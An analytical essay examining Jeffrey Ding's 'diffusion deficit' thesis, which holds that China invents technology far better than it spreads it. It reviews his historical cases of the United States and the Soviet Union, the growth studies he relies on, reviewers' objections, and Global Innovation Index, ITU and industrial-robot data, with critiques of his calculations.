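# Jeffrey Ding's diffusion deficit thesis about China's scientific and technological power

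## How technological power was measured, and what Ding proposed instead

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that analysts judging a country's strength in science and technology pay too much attention to who invents new technology. In his view, a country's long-run growth, and with it much of its power, depends on how widely its economy adopts new technology. He finds that China is far better at inventing technology than at spreading it, a gap he calls the diffusion deficit, and concludes that assessments based on invention overstate how far China will rise.

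Ding was an assistant professor at George Washington University when he published the argument. He had earlier held a fellowship at Stanford, according to *Book Talk Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a page on his 2024 book from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He circulated the article as a working paper in August 2022. In February 2023 he presented its findings to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, in his testimony *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*. The *Review of International Political Economy* published the final version, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, in 2024 (volume 31, issue 1).

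### The terms

Ding defines innovation capacity as a state's ability to introduce new scientific and technological advances, and diffusion capacity as its ability to spread new advances through its own economy, whether they originated at home or abroad. A rising power with strong innovation capacity but weak diffusion capacity has a diffusion deficit. Ding's historical example is the Soviet Union after 1950. A rising power with weak innovation capacity but strong diffusion capacity has a diffusion surplus, and his example is the United States before 1900.

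Innovation-centric assessments rely mainly on figures such as research spending, patents and papers. Ding argues that they mislead when a country's capacity to innovate differs greatly from its capacity to diffuse innovations. They then overstate the strength of a country with a diffusion deficit and understate that of a country with a diffusion surplus.

Much of the argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, which are used across most of an economy. Ding told The Wire China, a business magazine, that they have three characteristics: they keep improving, they have a wide variety of uses, and they deliver their full effect only once complementary technologies in other sectors have also changed. The last characteristic explains why an inventor's head start may matter little, since firms that had no part in the invention must make most of those changes.

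### From research to use

Ding sorted indicators into the two capacities using a "process-outcomes" model borrowed from Eliezer Geisler, a management scholar at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Geisler wanted to estimate what government, the economy and society gain from publicly funded research. His method follows research through four kinds of output, which he calls immediate, intermediate, pre-ultimate and ultimate.

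The process starts with inputs, which are the money for research and the people hired to do it. The laboratory then produces direct outputs. The National Academies' *Thinking Strategically* (2005), a report on metrics for American climate research that sets out the same stages, places publication counts at this one. Next, other organisations receive those outputs, transform them and pass them on, and links between universities and industry belong to this stage. Finally, businesses and households use the resulting products, and the benefit reaches the wider economy. Ding divides this sequence in the middle.

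| Stage | Typical indicators | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Research inputs | Research spending, quality of the leading universities | Innovation |
| Direct outputs | Scientific papers, patents | Innovation |
| Links to industry | Collaboration between universities and firms | Diffusion |
| Use in the economy | Access to and use of information and communications technologies, adoption of industrial robots | Diffusion |

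Alexopoulos (2010), in *Read all about it!! What happens following a technology shock?*, cites Geisler for the estimate that fewer than 20 percent of patents ever lead to a commercial product. Those that do can take a long time to reach the market. The photocopier's inventor patented it in the 1930s, but the first commercial machine didn't go on sale until 1950.

The model suits a single research programme better than it suits a country. It starts in a laboratory, but much of the technology that a country adopts comes from abroad, enters the sequence partway through, and does not appear in the country's own research figures. If anything, this strengthens Ding's case. In his testimony, Ding cited the economist Jakob Madsen's estimate that 93 percent of total factor productivity growth in the rich countries of the OECD derives from foreign knowledge. (Total factor productivity is the part of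 output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for.) The estimate covers many small economies, which do little of the world's research, so it is a poor guide to how much the United States or China depends on foreign knowledge.

### What analysts had been counting

Ding's evidence that existing assessments favour invention comes mainly from two reviews in the working paper. The first covers "power formulas", equations that combine indicators such as population, output and military spending into one score for each country. Ding collected 25 that include science and technology and could classify 14. Five of the 14 used only innovation indicators. The other nine mixed innovation and diffusion indicators; six of these leaned towards innovation and none towards diffusion.

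Ding's second review covered 60 journal articles. Twelve of them assessed China's capabilities as a rising power, and over 80 percent of those twelve (at least ten) favoured innovation indicators.

Ding also gave the commission a cruder measure, a word count of its own 2022 report to Congress, which contained "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. The reviews are better evidence, because an author can discuss adoption without using the word "diffusion".

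I would not expect anyone to dispute the direction of these results.

This evidence is limited because Ding did the sorting himself, eleven formulas dropped out, and a dozen articles is a small sample. A tilt towards invention isn't necessarily an error either, since a patent count will still rank countries correctly if those that invent most also adopt most.

Assessments of technological power tilt toward research budgets, patents and papers because governments and publishers already track them, while figures on adoption are harder to find, as Ding told Johanna Costigan in an interview for the magazine ChinaFile. The same scarcity limits anyone who wants to measure diffusion, including Ding.

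### First use and heavy use

The working paper gives a good example from the steel industry. In the older method, a mill poured molten steel into moulds, let it set into ingots, then reheated and rolled them. In continuous casting, the mill pours the steel into one end of a machine and draws a solid strand out of the other, which saves fuel and metal. The Soviet Union introduced continuous casting about five years before Japan, yet in 1980 it made 10.7 percent of its steel that way, compared with Japan's 59 percent.

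The Soviet Union had the process before Japan and would have ranked ahead by that measure, but Japan used it for a share of its steel more than five times as large. Economists call this the intensive margin of adoption, meaning how heavily a country uses a technology once it has it. A survey that records only whether a firm has a technology will miss most of a gap like the one between the Soviet Union and Japan.

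A single process in a single industry cannot establish a general pattern. For that Ding turns to three studies by economists.

### The evidence on growth

The most ambitious study is Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017; journal version 2018), which uses data on 25 technologies, from spindles to the internet, in 139 countries. They assumed that the curve of a technology's spread has the same shape everywhere, so countries' curves differ only by horizontal or vertical shifts. A horizontal shift is an adoption lag, the delay before the technology arrives, and a vertical shift is a difference in intensity of use. When they let the shape vary, they could not reject a common shape in 94 percent of cases.

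They then put both quantities into a growth model. When growth is steady, the logarithm of the income ratio between two groups of countries is

g × (difference in adoption lags) + (difference in log intensity) ÷ (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of income at the technological frontier and α is the share of intermediate goods in production, which they set at 0.3. For Western and non-Western countries in 1820, this gives 0.002 × 42.5 + 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.94, which makes the West roughly two and a half times as rich. Nearly all of that comes from intensity. A delay of 42.5 years costs little when the frontier advances by 0.2 percent a year; at the modern rate of 2 percent, the same delay would on its own make the West more than twice as rich.

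Over the next two centuries, countries' adoption lags converged, but their intensity of use diverged. In the paper's simulation, these two trends and the initial differences widen the income gap 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000, about three-quarters of the actual widening. Lags and intensity each explain half of the income divergence in the nineteenth century. Intensity explains the divergence in the twentieth. Without the growing gap in intensity, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

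In his working paper, Ding writes that this study covers 15 technologies and 166 countries. Those numbers match an earlier paper by Comin and Mestieri, who attribute around 40 percent of the variation in income per head to the intensive margin, meaning how much countries use a technology once they have adopted it. The error does not affect Ding's argument.

The "West" here is a bloc of 17 countries that includes the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, and intensity everywhere else is measured against that bloc's average. This hides differences among the leading powers. The model also takes new inventions as given, so it cannot be used to weigh a country's inventiveness against its capacity to adopt technology. It provides good evidence that heavy use of technology separates rich countries from poor ones, but little evidence about which of two great powers will grow faster.

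Michelle Alexopoulos counted the new technology books published in the United States each year from 1955 to 1997, then tested whether the counts predicted later output and productivity better than patents or research spending did. At a nine-year horizon, computer titles accounted for as much as 49 percent of the variation in GDP, while patents or research spending accounted for about 4 percent. History books, which she included to check for trends in publishing, had no such predictive power.

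Ding accurately describes the book counts as indicators of activities that spread information about new products and processes. The counts mark when a product reaches the market, though they are easily mistaken for measures of adoption. Alexopoulos argues that they "do not simply track diffusion". For example, new titles on the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, peaked much earlier than its sales. Her results are serious evidence against using patents to predict productivity over a few years, but they cover only one country and do not show whether a measure of actual use would predict it any better.

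In the third study, a 2017 working paper called *Engineering Growth*, William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo related the number of engineers and patents in American counties around 1880 to county incomes today. They controlled for literacy and for other educated professions such as law and medicine. Because prosperous places may attract engineers, they also used the Land Grant Colleges programme of 1862 to isolate differences in engineering that did not arise from local prosperity. Counties with one standard deviation more engineers in 1880 have incomes 16 percent higher today, and patenting contributed another 10 percent.

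Ding uses the difference between those two numbers as evidence for diffusion. The difference disappeared in a later version of the study, in which Valencia Caicedo and Maloney put the contributions of engineers and patenting at 10 percent each.

It is also unclear whether the number of engineers measures the capacity to innovate or to adopt technology. The study finds that engineers supported adoption, which favours Ding's reading, but Maloney and Valencia Caicedo, in their summary of the work, treat the density of engineers as a measure of "innovative capacity". Ding is not consistent either. In *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he lists the Soviet Union's employment of scientists and engineers under innovation capacity. Perhaps the Soviet engineers worked in research institutes and the American ones in mines and mills,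 but a headcount alone cannot show this. Counties also share a national market and a patent system, so inventions can pass between them far more easily than technology passes between rival states.

### Where the claim stops

Ding's claim concerns one part of technological power: a rising power's ability to exploit new technology and keep its economy growing faster than its rivals' over the long run. He told the commission that the claim has less bearing on prestige, control of global supply chains or military power, and that assessments centered on innovation may rightly take priority in those areas. A country could therefore have a severe diffusion deficit and still build formidable weapons or control a chokepoint in an industry that others depend on.

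Ding does not keep entirely to these limits. In the interview with Costigan, he argued that the Biden administration was too preoccupied with having a lead over China in military AI innovation. He expected AI to have its largest effect on military power over decades, as it spread through logistics, intelligence and other functions, based on the history of military electrification. This is a reasonable conjecture, but it rests on one precedent, and the growth studies provide no evidence for it.

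Ding also grants that the two capacities often go together. The state that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it widely, and a latecomer may lack the tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how, behind the original work. But a state can be stronger in one capacity than the other, because adoption also depends on factors such as openness to trade, the skills of the workforce and institutions that encourage technology transfer. Latecomers sometimes adopt a method faster than the state that pioneered it.

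This concession makes the thesis harder to test. When a country is strong or weak in both capacities, the two ways of measuring give much the same forecast, so its later growth cannot show which was better. A useful test requires a rising power with a wide gap between the two capacities, and there have been few.

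## The historical tests: the United States before 1900 and the Soviet Union after 1950

Ding tests the thesis on the United States between 1860 and 1890, his case of a diffusion surplus, and the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970, his case of a deficit. If the thesis is right, an analyst who looked only at innovation would have underestimated the United States and overestimated the Soviet Union. Later growth fits that prediction, since the American economy went on to overtake Britain's and Soviet growth faded.

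### The United States, 1860 to 1890

The working paper's main example is chemistry, where American science was weak. The country had few research fellowships, and only one American won the Nobel Prize in chemistry between 1901 and 1930. American work accounted for 7 percent of the citations in a British review of the field in 1904.

American strength lay in chemical engineering. Chemical engineers divided the manufacture of any chemical into a small set of standard steps, such as distillation, filtration and drying, which they called unit operations. An engineer who knew how to design a still for one product could design one for another, so methods could spread from industry to industry. By 1913 the United States led the world in chemical production.

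The citations, the Nobel prizes and the production figure all come from after the period under study, which ends in 1890. Early Nobel prizes often honoured work from decades before, so they are some evidence about the 1880s, but a count that runs to 1930 mostly reflects a later generation. A lead in total production is also partly due to population, since the United States had about 97 million people in 1913 and Germany, its main rival in chemicals, had about 67 million. It is therefore little evidence of how heavily firms used the new methods.

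### The Soviet Union, 1950 to 1970

The Soviet Union's innovation figures looked formidable. In 1970 it spent 3.28 percent of its national product on research, compared with 2.57 percent in the United States. American officials worried about a "scientific manpower gap", and Ding writes in an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute that they were preoccupied with a statistic showing that the Soviet Union had about twice as many new science PhDs as the United States. The 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, seemed to confirm the danger.

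The spending figure makes Soviet research look larger than it was, because it is a share of a much smaller economy. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, puts Soviet output per head at a little over a third of the American level in both 1964 and 1973. The Soviet population was about a fifth larger, which implies that total Soviet research spending in 1970 was roughly half the American total. Some of the error that Ding attributes to measuring innovation therefore came from using research spending as a share of output instead of total spending.

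The evidence on diffusion is stronger. In a Secret report of June 1969, *The Technological Gap: The USSR vs the US and Western Europe* (listed in the CIA's *Transmittal of OER Reports*), the agency's analysts concluded that in no major industry was the technology in use, on average, as advanced as in the United States or Western Europe. Soviet steel mills, for example, lagged in continuous casting and made only 12 percent of their steel by the oxygen process, which uses a jet of pure oxygen to burn the carbon out of molten iron. This takes well under an hour, compared with most of a working day in the older open-hearth furnace. A 1977 comparison of nine technologies across several countries ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering them but worst at spreading them through its economy.

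Ding attributes this to managers' incentives, and specialists on the Soviet economy largely agree. Planners gave each factory an output target and paid its managers bonuses for meeting it. Installing a new process stopped production for a time, which put those bonuses at risk. Exceeding the target also had a drawback because, as Harrison describes, planners then raised all later targets. Firms that made losses received subsidies, so outdated plants could keep operating.

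Soviet factories had similar trouble with imported machines. According to the CIA's *Longer Leadtimes*, a paper on Soviet use of Western technology, the state charged firms so little interest on equipment that they felt no hurry to get it working. Officials also discouraged contact with foreign suppliers, so factories often installed the machines badly. The economist Joseph Berliner argued in 1973 that technology crosses borders best through people, less well through products and worst through publications, and that the Soviets relied on publications most and people least. Cocks (1978) quotes Berliner's view that the problem within the country was partly organisational, because research institutes were separate from the enterprises that had to introduce their inventions.

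This evidence makes a convincing case that the Soviet Union was bad at spreading technology. It is harder to establish whether analysts who focused on innovation misjudged the country for that reason, and whether slow diffusion explains why its growth slowed.

### What Western analysts knew

Ding writes that scholars and policymakers came to see the Soviet Union as a "rising technological juggernaut", and that the productivity slowdown of the 1970s exposed their mistake. Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War* (2014) gives a rather different history. There was real alarm in the late 1950s. Allen Dulles, then director of the CIA, told a congressional committee in 1959 that if Soviet industry kept growing by 8 or 9 percent a year, the gap between the two economies would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970. But Dulles was extrapolating a growth rate, so his warning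 did not depend on figures for research spending or science degrees.

The alarm among economists did not last, either. In a 1964 study, CIA analysts found that productivity growth in Soviet industry had dropped from almost 5 percent a year in the late 1950s to about 2 percent in the early 1960s. Newspapers began reporting the slowdown that year, and in 1966 Rush Greenslade, the CIA's leading expert on the Soviet economy, called it "a now well-known story".

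This is a problem for Ding's test, which compares innovation indicators with diffusion indicators. Productivity was a third measure, and productivity figures showed trouble five years before the CIA's report on the technological gap. An analyst in 1964 could see that something was going wrong without knowing how Soviet mills made steel. The diffusion evidence could add a reason for the trouble, and with it some grounds for thinking it would last. That was valuable because officials at first blamed the slowdown on military spending, which Soviet leaders could have cut.

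The slowdown was also less dramatic at the time than it appears in hindsight. According to the CIA's revised figures of 1990, which Trachtenberg reproduces, the Soviet economy grew by 4.9 percent a year in the late 1960s, as fast as in the early 1950s, while the American economy grew by 3.1 percent. Soviet growth then fell sharply, to 3.0 percent in the early 1970s and 1.8 percent in the early 1980s. The Soviet economy evidently grew fast for two decades despite its poor record of adopting new technology.

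### Why Soviet growth slowed

Diffusion is only one of several explanations economists give for the fall. Harrison attributes much of the early slowdown to the end of recovery from the Second World War. He argues that growth in the 1950s was unusually fast because the country was returning to its pre-war path, and that it would have slowed under any policy. He does not think this explains the stagnation after 1973, for which he points to diminishing returns on investment, made worse by weak competition and isolation from world trade. He also warns against treating the earlier figures as evidence that the collapse after 1989 was inevitable, because diminishing returns did not have to become negative.

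A more direct challenge comes from Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*. They found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world once they controlled for investment and human capital. That sounds like support for Ding, since a country with plenty of machines and educated people was getting little out of them. But they could account for the slowdown without any fall in productivity growth. The standard way of dividing up growth shows how:

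growth of output = growth of productivity + s × (growth of capital) + (1 − s) × (growth of labour)

Here s is the share of output attributable to capital. Analysts usually hold s constant, and on that assumption Soviet productivity growth falls from 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. But if machines are poor substitutes for workers, each extra machine per worker adds less and less, and s shrinks. The same investment then produces less growth, even if productivity keeps rising at its old pace. Easterly and Fischer conclude in the working-paper version that this low substitutability caused the relative Soviet decline. Japan and Korea also relied on heavy investment, but their returns held up better. Defence spending contributed modestly to the Soviet decline as well.

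The two explanations may overlap. If Soviet factories did not adopt labour-saving methods, machines would have been poor substitutes for workers, and an economist looking only at national totals could not tell a failure of diffusion from a fixed feature of production. Harrison has doubts about the Easterly and Fischer account, which he says fits the growth figures but implies an implausible rate of return on Soviet capital before the mid-1960s. None of this refutes Ding, but the Soviet growth record alone cannot show how much of the decline was due to slow diffusion, because central planning affected growth in several ways at once. It slowed the spread of technology, led firms to hoard labour and materials, and kept failing plants open.

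Ding argues that attention to diffusion would have produced a more balanced assessment of the Soviet Union, which is a narrower claim than a theory of its collapse. His argument requires only that slow diffusion was one serious drag on Soviet growth among several, and the evidence supports this.

### What two cases can show

Ding knew how both cases ended when he chose them, and any trait that separated the two countries could pass the same test as diffusion. The United States rose with weak science, while the Soviet Union stalled with strong science. But the United States also had a market economy, open immigration and abundant land, and the Soviet Union had central planning, a vast military burden and little foreign trade. Any of these differences could replace diffusion in the comparison and still match both outcomes. More detail on either country would not fix this weakness.

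Ding needs countries with a wide gap between their capacity to innovate and their capacity to diffuse innovations, but that does not justify looking only at cases whose outcomes fit his thesis. A harder test would be to search for rising powers that kept growing despite a diffusion deficit, or stagnated despite a diffusion surplus.

Ding's inconsistent treatment of engineers also affects the Soviet comparison. If he had counted Soviet engineers towards diffusion, as he did American ones, the Soviet Union would have scored well on one indicator of diffusion, and the contrast between the two countries would have been less clear. His emphasis on Soviet science PhDs supports his argument, since a physics doctorate trains people for research and a course in running a chemical plant does not. But whether engineers count towards innovation or diffusion depends on where they work, and an analyst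 would need to know that before the economy stalled to have forecast the stall.

### The book and its reviewers

Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, narrows the argument to general-purpose technologies and attributes their spread to education and training that give many people the relevant engineering skills. It covers three industrial revolutions, adds Japan's failure to overtake the United States, and includes a statistical study of how computing spread across many countries.

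Japan is the most useful addition, because it led in consumer electronics and other fast-growing industries but still did not overtake the United States. Ding attributes this to the slower spread of computers through the Japanese economy. Yet Japan had been far ahead of the Soviet Union in using continuous casting. A country can evidently adopt one technology quickly and another slowly, so a single national "diffusion capacity" is a rougher idea than Ding suggests.

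Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, an October 2025 roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, and Ding replied. Some of their objections to the book also apply to the article.

David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, thinks population explains the Japanese case better. Japan had too few people to match the American economy, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American income per head. Ding replied that power depends on economic size combined with efficiency, and cited the political scientist Michael Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head. If China's economy equalled America's, China would score only a quarter as much on this measure, because its income per head would be a quarter of the American level. To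 match the American score, China would need an economy twice the size of America's, which would give it half the American income per head.

Ding then argued that China has further to go than Japan did. He wrote that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP reached 71 percent of America's and its GDP per head about 85 percent, while China's GDP is now around 65 percent of America's. But the first Japanese figure is based on market exchange rates and the second on purchasing power. Ding says Japan had about half the American population, so at 85 percent of American GDP per head its economy would have been about 43 percent the size of America's. Measured by purchasing power, China's economy is already larger than America's, so the comparison with Japan is much closer than Ding suggests.

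Kang's other objection to the article is stronger. He cites a figure from Ding's own book that attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to productivity. A poor country raises its productivity largely by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere, which the article says China does badly. Part of the gain came from market reforms and from farm workers moving into factories, and the figure doesn't cover the years after 2007. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a long-standing inability to absorb technology. Ding replied that China's level of productivity remains far below America's, which is true but does not explain three decades of rapid improvement.

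Daniel Drezner, of Tufts University, objects that nobody can say in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, so the theory explains the past better than it guides policy. Ding pointed to work by Sergio Petralia, who takes the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many different technical classes they fall into. Ding can use patents here without contradicting himself because he wants them to show a technology's range, not a country's strength. The objection is weaker against the article, which can compare how countries adopt technologies already in wide use. But it still applies whenever someone has to decide which technologies to include in the comparison.

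Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics", with nothing about who gains or loses when a technology spreads. Ding accepts that this needs more work. He suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to changing demands for skills, and that policies to spread technology struggle for support because their benefits are scattered across many groups. The omission matters in the Soviet case. Harrison describes how the government tried from 1965 to reward firms for sales and efficient production instead of gross output, and set up a state committee to speed up industrial innovation. Soviet leaders had seen much of the problem but would not give up the planning system that produced it. An account of diffusion that leaves out politics cannot explain when a government will give up such a system.

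Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, ask how one could recognise good training institutions before seeing the results. Ding concedes that he does not specify their form, which has ranged from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but says their function of widening and systematising engineering knowledge stays constant. This leaves the objection largely unanswered, because an institution's success at this function becomes visible only as the technology spreads. The objection applies less to Ding's article, which relies mainly on direct measures of adoption. But the article treats those measures as evidence of an underlying capacity, and rich countries can afford to adopt more of almost everything. Low adoption may therefore result from a country's poverty as well as prolong it.

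The historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful uptake, and by what measure. His question is relevant to Soviet statistics. Harrison explains that Soviet firms could negotiate higher prices for products that were "new" mainly on paper, which helped them meet targets set in roubles. A count of Soviet innovations would have included some of these products.

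## The data on China, and how they have changed since

To measure China's diffusion deficit, Ding broke existing rankings down into their component indicators. His main source was the Global Innovation Index (GII), a yearly ranking from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. WIPO combines roughly 80 indicators into one score for each economy. Ding used his process-outcomes model to sort the indicators into innovation and diffusion, then compared how China ranked on each.

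### How the calculation works

His innovation indicators include the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. His diffusion indicators include links between universities and businesses. Ding dropped indicators that could belong in either group, such as enrolment in tertiary education, since graduates may invent new technology or put existing technology to use. He then took the country's world rank on each remaining indicator and averaged the ranks within each group.

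The table below applies these steps to an invented country with seven indicators.

| Indicator (invented data) | World rank | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 5 | Innovation |
| Patents | 2 | Innovation |
| Scientific papers | 8 | Innovation |
| Access to ICT | 60 | Diffusion |
| Use of ICT | 40 | Diffusion |
| Links between universities and firms | 20 | Diffusion |
| Tertiary enrolment | 50 | Dropped |

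The innovation average is (5 + 2 + 8) ÷ 3 = 5, and the diffusion average is (60 + 40 + 20) ÷ 3 = 40, so the country has a gap of 35 places. Every indicator counts equally, so one very low rank can change the result a lot. If the country fell from 60th to 120th for access to ICT and its other ranks stayed the same, its diffusion average would worsen from 40 to 60.

### The results

In his testimony, Ding gave these averages for the 2020 GII. The last column subtracts one from the other.

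| | Innovation average | Diffusion average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China was within two places of the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind on diffusion. According to the working paper, China's gap also exceeded 30 places in 2014 and 2017. Its diffusion average improved by about five places between 2014 and 2020, while the American average improved by almost ten. China was therefore falling further behind on the measure that Ding thinks matters more for growth.

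Ding repeated the exercise with the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index (GCI) to check that the result did not depend on one index. China averaged about 15th on innovation and about 44th on diffusion, much the same as in the GII. The two indices are not fully independent, because both took some indicators from the Forum's survey of business executives. Ding also updated a set of 20 indicators that Michael Beckley had used to compare China with the United States.

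Ding told the commission that China had spread some technologies very widely, notably mobile payments and high-speed rail, but that its businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. According to the working paper, cloud services made up 29 percent of American firms' IT budgets in 2017, more than double the Chinese share.

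This measure is closer to the thesis than most of the GII because it concerns how firms produce things. But one of the sources Ding cites for slow adoption is the research institute of Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, which had a commercial reason to describe Chinese firms as behind. A share of the IT budget also doesn't measure the size of that budget, so a firm that spends very little on computing may still spend a large part of its budget on the cloud.

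Education offers a partial explanation for the deficit. Ding testified that in 2018 China spent a smaller share of GDP on public education than Brazil, Malaysia or Mexico, but a far larger share on research. The government met its research spending targets more consistently than its education targets. He also cited work suggesting that officials neglected low rates of upper secondary schooling, possibly because the Ministry of Education overstated the rates.

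### Problems with the averages

The United States also has a gap, of 15 places, though few people think it has a diffusion deficit. Some of China's 33-place gap therefore presumably comes from the way the calculation works.

One likely cause is size. An indicator that covers only a country's three best universities or three biggest corporate research budgets favors large countries, which have more universities and firms to pick from. Diffusion indicators are more often national averages or percentages, where size doesn't help, so large countries tend to look better at innovation than at diffusion. China's gap is still 18 places wider than America's, which leaves something to explain, but 18 is a better starting point than 33 for judging how unusual China is.

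Ding's comparisons with other countries are misleading. In the working paper, he likens China's two averages to the places of Israel and Russia, which came 13th and 47th overall in 2020. An average of indicator ranks can't be compared with an overall rank in this way, because hardly any country does well on every indicator and even the leaders have mediocre averages. The United States came third overall that year with averages of 11.9 and 26.9. China came 14th, according to WIPO's (2024) country profile. To find China's place on diffusion, Ding would have had to calculate the diffusion average for every economy and rank them. China would probably have come well above 47th.

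Ranks also don't show the size of differences. In WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), Switzerland in 1st place scored 9.4 points more than China in 10th. Slovakia in 47th scored only 4.3 points more than Georgia, which was also nine places lower. Scores are close together in the middle of the table, so a modest change in a country's score can move it several places. China's diffusion ranks are on average nearer the middle than America's, which makes the two countries' changes in rank between 2014 and 2020 hard to compare.

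Sorting the indicators also takes judgement. Links between universities and firms could count as innovation, since firms often work with universities to invent things. The GII measured those links in 2020 by asking executives for their opinion, and executives in Shanghai and Lisbon may have different ideas of good collaboration.

The most serious difficulty is that adoption tends to rise with income. ITU (2017), a report by the United Nations telecommunications agency on its own index, notes that the top-ranked countries also rank near the top for income per head. China's national averages combine factories in Shenzhen with villages in Gansu, and the country as a whole is still middle-income. Its low diffusion ranks may be roughly typical for that income.

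China is unusual in its record on innovation. *保持全球前十 全球创新指数折射中国创新活力* (Liu 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes WIPO's chief economist, Carsten Fink, as saying that China ranks far higher than its GDP per head would predict. In the 2025 Global Innovation Index, the next upper-middle-income country after China was Malaysia, in 34th place. On this reading, the gap between China's innovation and its adoption is wide because China is remarkably inventive for its income, and its adoption may be quite ordinary.

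That matters for Ding's forecast because, if adoption follows income, it should improve as China gets richer, whereas central planning held Soviet adoption back for reasons that growth did not remove. Comparing China with the United States can't separate these two possibilities, but comparing it with Malaysia, Türkiye or Brazil would help. Ding could fairly answer that China has to compete with the United States, not Malaysia, and that his figures show no sign of it catching up between 2014 and 2020. But that would show how far behind China is, not that it is unusually weak at spreading technology.

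### The ITU ranking

Ding's most striking figure comes from the International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) ICT Development Index. He told the commission that China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States, and cited the ITU's 2017 report.

The ITU report ranks countries for both 2016 and 2017. China was 83rd in 2016 and 80th in 2017. The United States was 16th in 2017, and its 2016 score puts it 15th that year. The gap was 68 places in 2016 and 64 in 2017. Ding seems to have subtracted America's 2017 rank from China's 2016 rank, which gives 67. The error makes little difference to his argument.

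Access to ICT and use of ICT each make up 40 percent of the index score, and skills make up the other 20 percent.

| Part of the index, 2017 | China's rank | US rank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 89 | 17 | 72 |
| Use | 69 | 20 | 49 |
| Skills | 81 | 3 | 78 |

China did best on use, the part closest to what Ding means by diffusion, and its gap with the United States was smallest there. The gap was widest on skills, which the ITU measured with years of schooling and enrolment rates. These included tertiary enrolment, the indicator Ding had dropped from the GII as ambiguous.

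The access ranking is odd too, because it rewarded countries for having landlines. Norway came third for use but 27th for access, mainly because so many Norwegians had given up their fixed telephones. The index covers phone subscriptions, home computers and internet users. It has little to do with whether factories run on modern software, where Ding sees China's weakness.

China was also catching up quickly. Its score rose from 5.17 to 5.60 in a single year, while America's rose from 8.13 to 8.18. That narrowed the gap by about an eighth, though China rose only three places in the ranking. ITU attributes much of China's improvement to new mobile broadband subscriptions. Although China ranked 80th in 2017, its score was above the world average of 5.11.

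The ITU had already planned to change the index the following year, but it published no further edition until 2023. The redesigned index uses different indicators and scores countries out of 100, so a current score can't be compared with China's old rank of 83rd to measure progress. That rank describes China a decade ago and shouldn't be used as evidence about China today.

### The Global Innovation Index since 2020

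China has continued to climb the GII, from 14th in 2020 to 11th in 2024, and entered the top ten for the first time in 2025. Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World’s Most Innovative Economies* (2026) reports that it was tenth again in 2026, with the United States third.

An overall rank cannot show whether invention or adoption was responsible. WIPO's account of 2025 points mostly to invention. China ranked second for research spending, led the world in patent filings, and overtook Switzerland in "knowledge and technology outputs", the part of the index that includes patents and papers. WIPO also notes that the United States ranked first for software spending. Software spending is a fair measure of how far an economy has adopted digital tools, so this ranking fits Ding's account of American strength.

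The index's scores for broad areas fit Ding's account less well. Two of these areas, infrastructure and business sophistication, contain several indicators of the kind he counted as diffusion, including ICT access, ICT use and links between universities and firms. WIPO (2023) ranked China 27th for infrastructure and 20th for business sophistication. A year later, WIPO ranked it 5th and 11th.

A country can't transform its infrastructure in a year, so a jump of 22 places is probably due more to changes in the indicators or their data than to changes in China. The infrastructure area also includes electricity output and capital investment, on which China does well regardless of how much its firms use computers. The rise in business sophistication is easier to believe, but that area includes research by companies, which Ding would count as innovation. These ranks are a reason to doubt that an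 average of 47 still describes China, but not a substitute for repeating the calculation indicator by indicator.

A new calculation would not match the old one exactly, because WIPO keeps revising its list of indicators. The 2025 edition had 78. Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition has 79, and the contents of WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) show a new one on foreign investment in research and high technology. The GCI has no newer data to use, because the World Economic Forum last published that ranking in 2019.

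WIPO divides the GII differently, into inputs, such as institutions, infrastructure and research spending, and outputs, such as patents, papers and exports. It ranked China 26th for inputs and 6th for outputs in 2020, and 23rd and 7th in 2024. Several of Ding's diffusion indicators are inputs, and patents and papers are outputs, so this gap overlaps with the one Ding describes. But WIPO treats a country that ranks higher for outputs than inputs as one that gets good results from limited resources, while Ding treats much of the same pattern as a weakness. The ranks can't settle which of them is right, because that depends on whether patents and papers lead to growth without wide adoption. Ding's evidence that they don't comes from the growth studies and the Soviet case.

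### Robots, cloud computing and electric cars

Industrial robots appear to be the clearest evidence against the article. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reported that China had 246 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2020, slightly fewer than the 255 in the United States. For 2023 it reported 470 in China and 295 in the United States. If those figures are right, Chinese factories went from rough parity to a lead of more than 50% in three years, and robots no longer belong on Ding's list of technologies that Chinese firms have been slow to adopt.

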